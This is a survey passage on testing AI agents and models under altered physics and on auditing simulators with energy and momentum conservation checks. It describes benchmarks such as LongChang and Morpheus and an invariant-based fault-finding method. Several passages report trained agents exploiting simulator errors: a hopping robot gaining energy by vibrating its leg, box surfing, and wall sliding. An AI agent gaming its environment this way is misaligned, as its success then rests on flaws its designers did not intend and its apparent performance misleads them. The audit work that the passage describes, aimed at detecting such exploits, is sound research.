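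If nobody tells the agent that a law has changed, it has to notice something odd, decide to investigate, run suitable experiments and draw the right conclusion. It can fail at any of these steps, so a low score is hard to interpret without a record of what the agent did.

### Changing the physics and nothing else

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of ordinary levels and 50 per cent of new levels with weaker gravity. The drop could be due to the new layouts, the weaker gravity or both. A matched design avoids this problem by testing the policy on the same levels under both gravity settings.

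Interphyre, a set of two-dimensional puzzles by Chandra and colleagues, lets researchers change gravity, friction and bounciness without changing the layout, whereas Kinetix varies the physics and layout together. Chandra and colleagues took one catapult puzzle and a ball placement that solves it, then changed one setting at a time. With weaker gravity, the launched ball flew over the basket. Without friction it fell short, and with bouncier collisions it overshot. Each failure calls for a different correction, so how an agent adjusts its next attempt could show whether it understands what has changed.

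A change in physics can also make a puzzle impossible. Interphyre comes with 250,000 puzzles for which an exhaustive search found at least one solution. Researchers who change the gravity need to repeat the search before they can attribute a failure to the agent.

Interphyre also lets researchers change the engine's time step, a useful control because the time step has no counterpart in real physics. Reducing the step from 0.01 to 0.005 seconds in the hopping robot's engine would lower the speed gained by letting the leg vibrate for three seconds from 6.3 to 3.0 metres per second. Pushing off at once would give 1.4 metres per second with either step. A large change in performance after a change in time step therefore suggests that a policy depends on the engine's numerical errors.

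*Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) also uses a matched design, but with images. It contains 500 scenes, each with one correct image and ten that each break one physical relation, for example by showing a shadow that points the wrong way or leaving out a reflection. One group of test images breaks these relations using methods absent from the training images, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognising traces of the editing. *CoPhy* (2019) also compares pairs of scenes, but it moves or removes an object and leaves the physics unchanged, so it tests whether a model can predict a new outcome under familiar laws.

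### Orbits without gravity

A network can predict motion almost perfectly without learning the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen.

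The researchers then kept the law of gravity the same but changed the question. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it further on a small set of new examples. These gave the true force at 1 per cent of the recorded points along the orbits in our own solar system. A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed few examples to fill in the rest, but its predictions were poor. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same amount of data.

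They next fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five random samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the method that received the true state.

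Symbolic regression returns a formula even if the numbers follow no simple rule. The five unrelated formulas therefore mainly suggest that the network's answers followed no such rule, and they should not be treated as laws that the network uses. In a broader test with a similar result, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small sets of examples, in which the correct answer was always a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for similar ones.

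The network could not infer a planet's mass from its orbit, because the simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other and on the sun. This is a possible objection to the tests, but the test in our solar system did not require the masses, because the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1. In the test of force strength, the training data included two known forces from each test system, which is enough to work out the effect of the masses. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and symbolic regression again found a wrong law.

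The training orbits came from solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position directly, so they contained none of the energy drift that a time-stepping engine can produce. Even with this error-free data, the network did not learn Newton's law. It seems to have learned little beyond what it needed to predict positions. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right.

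### Video models and changed conditions

Video models could also produce realistic motion under familiar conditions without having learned a law that applies elsewhere. A study of extrapolation might train a model on slow balls and test it on fast ones. *MultiEcho* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) cites PhyWorld (Kang and colleagues, 2025) as an earlier study of how models generalise to other physical conditions.

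Zhu and Zhang tested five existing models, without further training, on nine simulated systems that included springs, collisions and heat flow. They made groups of short videos that differed in only one physical property, such as how fast heat spreads through a material, and compared the models' outputs. This let them measure separately whether a model's output reflected the change and whether it changed in the physically correct way.

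One of the models, Cosmos3-Nano, generates video. Zhu and Zhang tried to recover the changed physical property from the first frame it generated. The median R² across 24 properties was 0.78 for the generated frames and 0.97 for the simulator's true frames, where 1 means perfect recovery. The median for generated frames fell to 0.53 when the researchers added a written description of the scene and made the model follow it more closely.

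Another model, LeWM, represents each frame as a list of numbers and predicts the next list. Its outputs changed regularly with the speed of heat flow, but the errors in its predicted changes were about as large as the true changes, so it did about as well as a model that predicted no change. LeWM had trained on videos of a simulated robot arm, so its poor predictions of heat flow are not surprising. But a regular response to a changed law is not enough to show that a model has learned the law.

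### When researchers assign the investigation

Language models can investigate an unfamiliar law and describe it, which most robot policies can't do. In most tests of this ability, researchers tell the model what to look for. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes NewtonBench as one such test, in which an agent chooses input values, receives exact results and has to find a hidden law.

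Measurement is harder in *MAD Physics* (Jain, Bennani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulations of moving bodies, fluids and quantum particles. The agent has a fixed budget for observing a system it cannot influence. It chooses what to measure, when and how precisely, and more precise measurements use more of the budget. It must then predict the system's state at a later time.

Some of the simulations have altered laws. In one, gravity falls off as 1/r instead of 1/r². The two laws are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of distances, so the choice of measurements matters. If they give the same force at a distance of 1, they differ by only 10 per cent at 1.1 but by a factor of three at 3. In another simulation, a body becomes harder to accelerate in directions in which it has recently accelerated. Jain and colleagues report weaknesses in how four Gemini models explored and collected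 data, but the newest was Gemini 3 Flash, so later models may do better.

MAD Physics scores predictions instead of formulas because several formulas can fit a few noisy measurements. But an agent might predict well without finding the law, as the orbit network did.

Chandra and colleagues used a third assigned test, DiscoverPhysics, to study whether an agent can build on earlier experiments. They had Claude Sonnet 5 investigate simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, with or without written rules from earlier experiments in the same kind of world. A second language model scored Claude's explanations from 0 to 1. The rules raised the average score from 0.52 to 0.85 in one kind of world and from 0.58 to 0.92 in another.

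An agent may also understand an experiment but be unable to carry it out. EmbodiedLab contains 35 laboratory tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as measuring the strength of gravity, and the correct answers change from one trial to the next. The best of seven agents, based on Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 41.4 per cent of the tasks. On five tasks, Gao and colleagues had software carry out every physical operation that the agents chose. The success rates of three agents then rose from at most 20 per cent to at least 70 per cent. Explaining the experimental method did not help any of them. Their low scores on these tasks were therefore mostly due to poor control of the arm.

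### LongChang: laws that nobody mentions

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice altered physical laws on their own. Its system, LongChang, puts a model in a room simulated in MuJoCo, with balls and boxes, and asks it only to explore freely and report what it learns. The model can push, throw and move the objects, or build devices such as a pendulum. After each action, it receives the objects' positions and motion as numbers.

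One scene has ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 has one altered law. For example:

- Heavy objects fall more slowly, according to the formula in the throwing example.
- Gravity rises and falls by 30 per cent in a six-second cycle.
- Two balls swap colours when they touch.
- Every third contact between the red and blue balls sends both upward.
- The green ball copies the red ball's launch 12 seconds later.

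Twelve models each explored every scene for up to 100 turns. Another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judged their reports. A report counted as a discovery only if it identified the altered law, including the objects and conditions it applied to, and if the exploring model's experiments supported every claim in the report.

| Model | Law correct (%) | Claims supported (%) | Discovery (%) | Control reports rejected |
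|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0 | 97.6 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 |
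| DeepSeek Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The percentages correspond to 42 runs per model, or three in each altered scene. GPT-6 Astra therefore made seven discoveries, and the other models made none. But Claude Opus 5 identified the law in seven runs, almost as many as Astra's eight. Their discovery rates differ so much because of the second check, which a report fails if any claim goes beyond the evidence. No person checked the verdicts, and the judging model came from the same developer as Astra.

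Astra's reports were usually well supported but incomplete. In a scene where red balls attracted each other, one report showed that the tested balls did so, but not how the force depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls.

In the last scene, a constant force drives the red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. Astra was holding the blue ball when the red one began to move by itself. It postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay and checked whether pushing the blue ball also reset the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its original plan. It stopped early in every run, after 11 turns on average.

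Yang and colleagues also tested what helped Astra. When they told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about the scene, its discovery rate rose from 16.7 to 28.6 per cent. Without the option to build devices, the rate fell to 4.8 per cent. Each difference was five runs out of 42, so both could be due to chance. Raising the limit from 100 to 500 turns did not help, because Astra usually stopped after about 40. Astra also made no discoveries in three harder scenes that a language model had designed from one of its corrected mistakes.

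In the control scene, where no physical law had been changed, the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports (36.1 per cent) because they claimed an altered law or explained ordinary physics without enough evidence. For example, DeepSeek Flash concluded that a grey tile had less friction than the floor because a ball travelled farther after a push on the tile. But the ball was already moving before each push, and a different starting speed could explain why it travelled farther.

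Even the control scene departs from ordinary physics, because MuJoCo only approximates it. If a model had noticed one of MuJoCo's errors and reported it accurately, the judge might have rejected the report as a false alarm.

### Do language models and trained policies fail for the same reason?

A language model that assumes textbook physics in an altered world makes a similar mistake to a policy that still relies on its physics engine's errors when it runs in the real world, since both apply a rule where it doesn't hold. But researchers can tell the language model the new law in a sentence, while most policies need further training, or new experience if they have a memory.

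The LongChang results suggest that reliance on textbook physics explains only some of the failures. Some models reported altered laws in the control scene, which would not happen if they always applied textbook physics. Even with the information that a law might have changed and a clue to what it was, Astra made no discovery in 30 of 42 runs. Designing good experiments and working out the exact conditions of a law seem to have been larger obstacles for it.

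Language models also fail in scenes that follow textbook physics. Chandra and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra solved 6 and 0 per cent of the puzzles on two of Interphyre's hardest levels without rules from earlier experiments, and 100 and 76 per cent with them. Knowing the laws of motion was not enough to predict exactly where a ball would land after a series of collisions. A model's score in an altered world is therefore hard to interpret without its score in the same scene under ordinary physics.

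A better test of the cause would be to tell the language model the altered law and ask it to predict what will happen. If it still gave the textbook answer, it would be relying on memorised physics. If it answered correctly, it would have failed earlier because it had not discovered the law. For a policy, researchers could compare how quickly it and an untrained network learn the altered law. If the policy learned faster, something from its earlier training would have carried over.

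Changing only the time step would further separate the two causes. A policy that depends on numerical errors could fail even under the same physical laws. A language model that works from a textbook should do about as well as before, unless it also uses rules from earlier experiments in the same engine. Chandra and colleagues' agents, for example, wrote catapult rules containing exact distances that could be wrong at a different time step.

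## Checking conservation laws, 2015 to 2026

A conservation audit can use recordings of ordinary motion, whereas testing an agent under changed laws requires new experiments. Researchers calculate an invariant, a quantity that stays constant under correct physics, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum or the length of a rigid link. The residual is the amount it changes.

Researchers can check conservation laws in a physics engine, a learned simulator or the recorded motion of an agent, and a violation means something different in each case. An engine may create energy in situations that no policy reaches, but if an agent ends up with more energy than its motors supplied, the error has already affected its behaviour. Learned simulators often produce only video, so researchers first have to estimate positions and speeds from the images.

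### Energy and momentum balances

A robot's energy doesn't stay constant, because its motors add energy and friction removes it. The auditor therefore checks a balance:

change in energy = motor work − losses

The energy includes the energy of motion, of height and of any stretched springs. Suppose a robot gains 50 joules during a jump while its motors do 30 joules of work. Losses can't be negative, so at least 20 joules are unexplained. If the auditor also knows that friction removed 5 joules, the unexplained gain is 25. The auditor has to include the work done by anything else that pushes the robot, such as another agent or a moving platform. The balance would immediately reveal the exploit in the case of the hopping robot, whose leg turned 1 joule of motor work into almost 20.

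The momentum of a group of bodies changes only if something outside the group pushes on it:

change in momentum = outside force × time

Box surfing, in which hide-and-seek agents rode on boxes by pushing themselves along, fails this check. If a 60-kilogram agent standing on a 40-kilogram box accelerates with it from rest to 1 metre per second, the two gain 100 kilogram-metres per second of forward momentum. Only the floor could supply that momentum, but friction from the floor pushes a sliding box backward, so all of it is unexplained.

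An energy balance could miss this exploit. The agent and box gain 50 joules, but if the auditor counts the force that drives the agent as a motor, that force's work accounts for both the gain and the friction losses. The auditor also has to decide how to treat the force when the agent runs on the floor, where it can reasonably stand in for feet pushing against the ground. It can't stand in for them when the agent is on a box.

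Some exploits pass both the energy and momentum checks. Agents trained in Habitat, a simulator of scanned buildings, learned to slide along walls. A body that hits a frictionless wall at 45 degrees keeps its speed along the wall and loses half its kinetic energy. Conservation laws permit this slide because the energy balance allows for losses and the wall supplies the change in momentum, but a real robot with bump sensors would have stopped. An auditor who can't measure energy losses also won't notice friction that is too weak.

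### Comparing physics engines

*Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) compares Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX by running the same models in each. The three researchers develop MuJoCo, but they report tests on which it did badly.

One model, called the astronaut, was a humanoid floating without gravity or a floor. Its motors can move its limbs but can't change its total momentum. With the motors, joint limits and contacts switched off, its energy should stay constant too. The ranking of the engines depended on which law was checked. MuJoCo conserved energy far better than the other engines when it used a Runge-Kutta method, which calculates the forces at several points within each time step. But it conserved linear momentum less well than engines that track the position of each body separately. MuJoCo tracks joint angles instead, which keeps the limbs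 attached but lets errors in the total momentum build up.

PhysX and Havok ignored Coriolis forces, which arise in rotating systems. Erez and colleagues explain that game engines make such compromises, or add artificial damping, to keep simulations stable. An audit that looks only for energy gains would not detect artificial damping, which removes energy. These results apply to the 2015 versions of the engines.

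Most robots conserve neither energy nor momentum, so the researchers also used a test that works for any model. They ran each engine with a time step of 1/64 millisecond, restarted it with larger steps from points along that run, and measured how far the bodies deviated from the original run over short intervals. Deviations were smallest in MuJoCo and largest in PhysX and Havok. But the test compared each engine only with itself, so it can't detect a force that an engine always leaves out.

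The Runge-Kutta method lost its advantage once bodies touched, so an engine that conserves energy well in free motion may still handle contacts poorly. The largest time step at which a simulated robot hand kept hold of its object was 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 0.25 in ODE and about 0.03 in Bullet.

### Scoring generated video

Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, applied conservation checks to video models. Their test, Morpheus, contains about 130 filmed experiments with objects such as falling balls, pendulums and colliding bodies. A model receives one or more frames and generates the rest of the video. Software then tracks the objects, and the researchers calculate quantities that should stay constant. For a falling ball, one of these is the energy per unit of mass:

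E/m = ½v² + g·y

where v is the speed, y the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. The ball's sideways speed should also stay constant. The less these quantities vary, the closer the invariance score is to 1. Another score measures how well the path fits the equations of motion.

Unlike a comparison with the original recording, a conservation check accepts any physically possible path. A single frame doesn't show how fast a ball is moving, so many continuations are correct. Pairs of real recordings of thrown balls scored only 0.01 out of 1 on a standard measure of overlap.

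An object that never moves conserves its energy perfectly, so Morpheus rejects videos with very little motion and gives them an invariance score of zero. It does the same for videos in which objects vanish or multiply. It rejected more than 45 per cent of the videos from PyramidalFlow and LTX-Video, which often left the object motionless.

The real videos scored at least 0.90 for invariance and 0.96 to 0.99 for fit to the equations. Wan2.1 had the best combined score of any model, 0.66, but it had received the last frame as well as the first. A simulator for training an agent can't receive the last frame, because the outcome depends on what the agent does. Cosmos-Predict2 scored 0.59 with several opening frames and 0.50 with only one.

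Tragoudaras and colleagues also had three people rate 42 videos for physical realism and found a rank correlation of 0.71 between the average ratings and the Morpheus scores. A vision-language model trained to judge physical realism was much less reliable, passing only 23.6 per cent of the real videos, compared with 13.9 per cent of the generated ones.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) reports a similar gap between smooth video and correct physics. It tests eight video models on 40 tasks, including whether momentum is conserved in collisions and mass in melting ice. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a simulator, unlike a system that only predicts the next step, to be consistent with the laws of its domain, a requirement the models in Morpheus do not meet.

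A model with small average errors can also respond wrongly to a change. When Zhu and Zhang made smaller and smaller changes to how fast heat spread through a material, the error in the video model's response stopped shrinking, so it grew relative to the true effect.

### How an audit can find a wrong constant

A simulator can also conserve the wrong quantity. Suppose gravity should be 10 metres per second squared, but an engine uses 12. A ball dropped from 5 metres then lands with a squared speed of 120 instead of 100. The engine keeps v² + 24y constant, where v is speed and y is height, so energy is conserved under its own value for gravity. To notice the fault, an auditor needs the correct formula, v² + 20y, which rises from 100 to 120 when it should stay constant.

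*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, preprint, September 2026) presents a method that detects such faults and can identify the wrong constant. Its main example is Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the middle joint. The agent observes the cosine and sine of each joint angle, along with two rotation speeds.

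Some of Acrobot's invariants are constraints that hold at every moment, such as cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for each angle θ. Its energy stays constant during an unpowered swing but differs from one swing to another. The energy is a polynomial in the observed numbers, with eight terms that each contain at most three factors.

To recover this formula from recordings, the method lists all products of up to three observed numbers and calculates how much each changes between pairs of moments. It then looks for a weighted sum in which the changes cancel. For the falling ball, v² rises by 120 while y falls by 5, so v² + 24y doesn't change.

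Some sums stay constant whatever the physics. For example, cos²θ + sin²θ − 1 is always zero, and so is its product with any rotation speed. Acrobot has 14 independent sums of this kind. The method removes them using a Gröbner basis, a standard form for a set of polynomial equations. It then picks the remaining sum that varies least, and accepts it only if it varies less than a tenth as much as the next best.

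The audit has two stages. In screening, the researchers use the correct formulas to calculate each invariant in recordings from a trusted simulator and from the one they are testing. An invariant is broken if it varies significantly more in the tested simulator. In attribution, they recover the tested simulator's formula and adjust one constant at a time in the textbook formula until the two match. For the ball, the recovered formula has 24 where the textbook formula has 2g, so the engine's gravity must be 12. If no single constant explains the recovered formula, the researchers report this instead of naming the closest fit.

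### Fifteen deliberate faults

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael put 15 faults into copies of Acrobot and Reacher, a simulated two-link arm. Seven were wrong constants, such as a link with a mass of 1.3 instead of 1. Two changed the forces, two changed the stepping method or time step, and four distorted the observations. Two simulators without faults served as controls.

The table compares screening with two tests that check for any difference between recordings. A fault counts as located if the test identifies exactly the invariants that the fault breaks.

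| Test | Noise | Faults detected | Faults located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | None | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 2 |
| Screening | 0.001 | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0 of 2 |
| Direct comparison, same starting states | None | 15 of 15 | – | 0 of 2 |
| Direct comparison, same starting states | 0.001 | 15 of 15 | – | 0 of 2 |
| Neural network that tells recordings apart, different starting states | None | 12 of 15 | – | 1 of 2 |

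Direct comparison detected every fault even with noise, but it can't identify which law was broken, and it needs recordings that start from the same states. The neural network gave a false alarm for a healthy Acrobot because different starting states produced different motion.

Without noise, attribution identified the wrong constant in all seven faults that had one, with an error of at most about one part in ten million. For seven of the other eight faults, it correctly found that no single constant could explain the fault. The eighth broke an invariant that contains no constant to adjust. With noise of 0.001, attribution identified only two of the seven wrong constants. For faults that affect Acrobot's energy, it failed even at noise of 0.00001, so it suits recordings from simulators better than those from real robots.

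Screening's success comes mostly from the list of correct laws. An ordinary statistical test found 14 of the 15 faults when it was run on the residuals instead of the raw observations. The formulas don't have to be exact for this purpose, since errors of up to about 0.01 per cent in their coefficients reduced the number of faults found by at most one.

### The audit of 350 release pairs

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael then looked for faults that nobody had planted. They compared 350 pairs of software releases across eleven standard reinforcement learning environments, running both releases in each pair from the same starting states with the same actions. The recordings were bit-for-bit identical in the 275 pairs that didn't use MuJoCo. In the other 75, they found only differences they attribute to rounding. They found no evidence that any release had changed the physics.

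The audit found a small inconsistency in Reacher. The agent observes the arm's joint angles at the end of a time step, but the fingertip position comes from an earlier stage of the calculation. The two disagree by about six billionths, too little to affect any agent's score. The researchers noticed it because other constraints on the same observations held about a billion times more precisely. One extra function call removed the discrepancy.

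Acrobot's standard time step of 0.2 seconds is so long that the system's energy drifts noticeably even when every constant is correct. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael simulated Acrobot with shorter steps and introduced errors of up to 30 per cent in a mass or a length.

| Time step (seconds) | Energy drift (parts per million) | Smallest error located |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, as released | 3,550 | None |
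| 0.05 | 4.2 | 0.1 per cent or less |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.1 per cent or less |

Screening checks for extra variation in the energy, so it can't attribute a small variation to a wrong mass if the correct simulator varies by a similar amount. At the standard time step, a 30 per cent mass error made the residual 3.3 times larger than in the correct Acrobot. A difference this large had a 1.7 per cent probability of arising by chance, just above the researchers' 1 per cent limit, so more recordings might have been enough to locate the fault. The drift masks the error only in the energy check, and the error was obvious in a direct comparison from the same starting state.

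### Do built-in laws improve predictions?

Many researchers try to improve neural networks' predictions by using conservation laws. Some add a training penalty for breaking the laws, while others build the laws into the network's structure. A Hamiltonian neural network, which Samuel Greydanus and colleagues described in 2019, learns a formula for the energy and derives the motion from it. A Lagrangian network works similarly but uses a different formula from mechanics. ConCerNet, a 2023 method by Wang Zhang and colleagues, learns which quantities stay constant and corrects each prediction to conserve them.

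Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested the penalty method by training 84 networks to predict Acrobot's motion, with penalties of different strengths. Without a penalty, the networks' predictions stayed close to the true motion for an average of 45.9 steps. None of the penalties improved on this. The weakest made almost no difference, and the strongest cut the average by about 37 steps and made the single-step error 64 times as large.

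This result doesn't rule out a benefit from obeying the laws, because even the strongest penalty reduced violations over 100-step predictions by only 21 per cent. The experiment also didn't include networks with the laws built into their structure. Single-step error predicted long-term accuracy better than the residual did, but researchers can calculate the residual without knowing the true motion.

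Built-in structure also has limitations. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael point out that Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks assume a form that systems with motors and friction don't have. A network can also conserve its learned energy when that energy is wrong, like the engine with the wrong gravity. Chemists have met this problem when simulating molecules with learned energy formulas. *Energy-conserving molecular dynamics is not energy conserving* (2023) argues that checking energy conservation is of little use in these simulations, because the molecules often fall apart unrealistically anyway. It adds that other learned methods produce reasonable motion without necessarily conserving energy.

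Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also tested whether an agent learns better from a correct energy formula than from a wrong one. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing the free end above a line and loses a point for every step it takes. They added a reward for bringing the energy closer to its value in the upright position, which raised the average score during training from −147.8 to −91.3. They then used energy formulas from models in which the second link had the wrong mass.

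| Energy formula for the added reward | Average score during training |
|---|---|
| No added reward | −147.8 |
| Correct mass | −91.3 |
| Mass 10 per cent too high | −90.8 |
| Mass 30 per cent too high | −88.6 |
| Mass 100 per cent too high | −90.8 |
| Mass 300 per cent too high | −100.5 |

Formulas made of random terms did worse on average than no added reward, so the benefit came from the physics, but the formula only had to be roughly right. Final scores were almost the same with the correct formula as with no added reward, so the added reward mainly made learning faster. The experiment shows that successful training is poor evidence that the physics behind a reward is correct. It doesn't show that training in a simulator with the wrong mass is harmless, because all of these agents trained in the normal Acrobot and only the added reward used the wrong mass.

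### False alarms, chaos and contact

Computers round numbers, so even a correct simulator leaves small residuals. In tests of OpenMM, a program that simulates molecules, the energy of a protein drifted steadily upward when the calculations used low-precision numbers, but only fluctuated slightly with higher precision.

Rounding also affected the screening method. Its statistical test depends only on which residuals are larger, not by how much, so a consistent difference in the seventeenth digit can register as a broken law. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael therefore ignore residuals below one hundred-millionth. Without this limit, one version of the test gave false alarms in 10.2 per cent of 500 comparisons between healthy copies of Acrobot, when the intended rate was 1 per cent. That version also counted several pieces of one recording as independent evidence. When they counted each recording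 once, the highest false-alarm rate in any setting was 1.4 per cent.

An auditor can also create a false alarm by miscalculating the motor's work. Suppose a motor applies a torque of 10 newton-metres while a joint accelerates steadily from rest to 2 radians per second in a tenth of a second. If the auditor calculates the work from the starting speed, the result is zero, but the average speed gives the correct answer, 1 joule. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tried both approaches when they estimated friction in a motorised Acrobot from the energy balance. Using average speeds, they found a clear balance in 14 of 15 settings and estimated friction to within 0.33 per cent of the true values, whereas starting speeds gave a clear balance in only 2 of 15, with errors of up to 96 per cent.

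Chaos makes it hard to compare two simulators by their motion. InvertedDoublePendulum, one of the environments in the release audit, simulates two linked poles balanced on a cart. In 13 pairs of releases, the motion differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step. In one of these pairs, the difference then grew about tenfold every 32 steps, and after several hundred steps it looked like a major change in the physics. The researchers avoided this false alarm by checking the first step. Chaos is less of a problem for a conservation check on a single recording, because energy should stay constant along every correct path, however unpredictable.

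Conservation laws are harder to check in motion that involves contact. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tried their method for recovering invariants on Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated runners. It correctly found none, because motors, friction and the ground constantly change the runners' energy. The method therefore can't check the kind of motion in which many simulator exploits occur.

An energy balance still works for contact if it covers the whole collision. Suppose a ball hits a slightly soft floor with 10 joules of energy, stops for an instant and leaves with 8. If the auditor starts when the ball stops and ignores the energy stored in the floor, the ball seems to gain 8 joules from nowhere. Over the whole bounce it loses 2 joules, which is normal. The can that PhysX threw out of a basket would still fail this check, because it gained 2.4 joules that nothing had supplied.

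### Auditing a trained agent

These studies audited engines and video models, but not the behavior of agents after open-ended training. The closest case is Zhou and colleagues' work on thrown cans. A similar study of an open-ended agent would record positions, speeds, motor forces and contact forces at every engine step, then calculate how much energy and momentum remained unexplained in each episode.

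The researchers would have to add up the residuals over a whole episode, because an agent can accumulate many small energy gains. If each of 10,000 steps adds 0.001 joules, the total is 10 joules. Independent random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1 joules. A check with a limit of 0.01 joules per step would miss both.

A trained agent may also have larger residuals simply because it moves faster, and engines are less accurate for fast motion. The researchers would therefore compare it with a scripted agent moving at similar speeds in the same levels. If the trained agent's unexplained energy grew during training and was much higher than the scripted agent's, this would suggest that training had favoured the error.

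The researchers could test whether the agent needs the extra energy by repairing the engine and rerunning the same levels, as Zhou and colleagues did with PhysX. Suppose the agent succeeds in 80 per cent of levels before the repair, and half of its successes involve a large unexplained energy gain. If its success rate stays the same after the repair, the gains were incidental. If the rate falls to 45 per cent while the scripted agent's stays the same, the trained agent relied on the error. Running the test on both training and held-out levels would show whether the agent also relies on the error in new tasks.

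The auditor would also have to allow for rules that the designers intended. In the later version of XLand, for example, objects can turn into other objects when they touch. If a moving light object becomes a heavy one, its energy and momentum may change, but this is part of the game and not an error in the engine.
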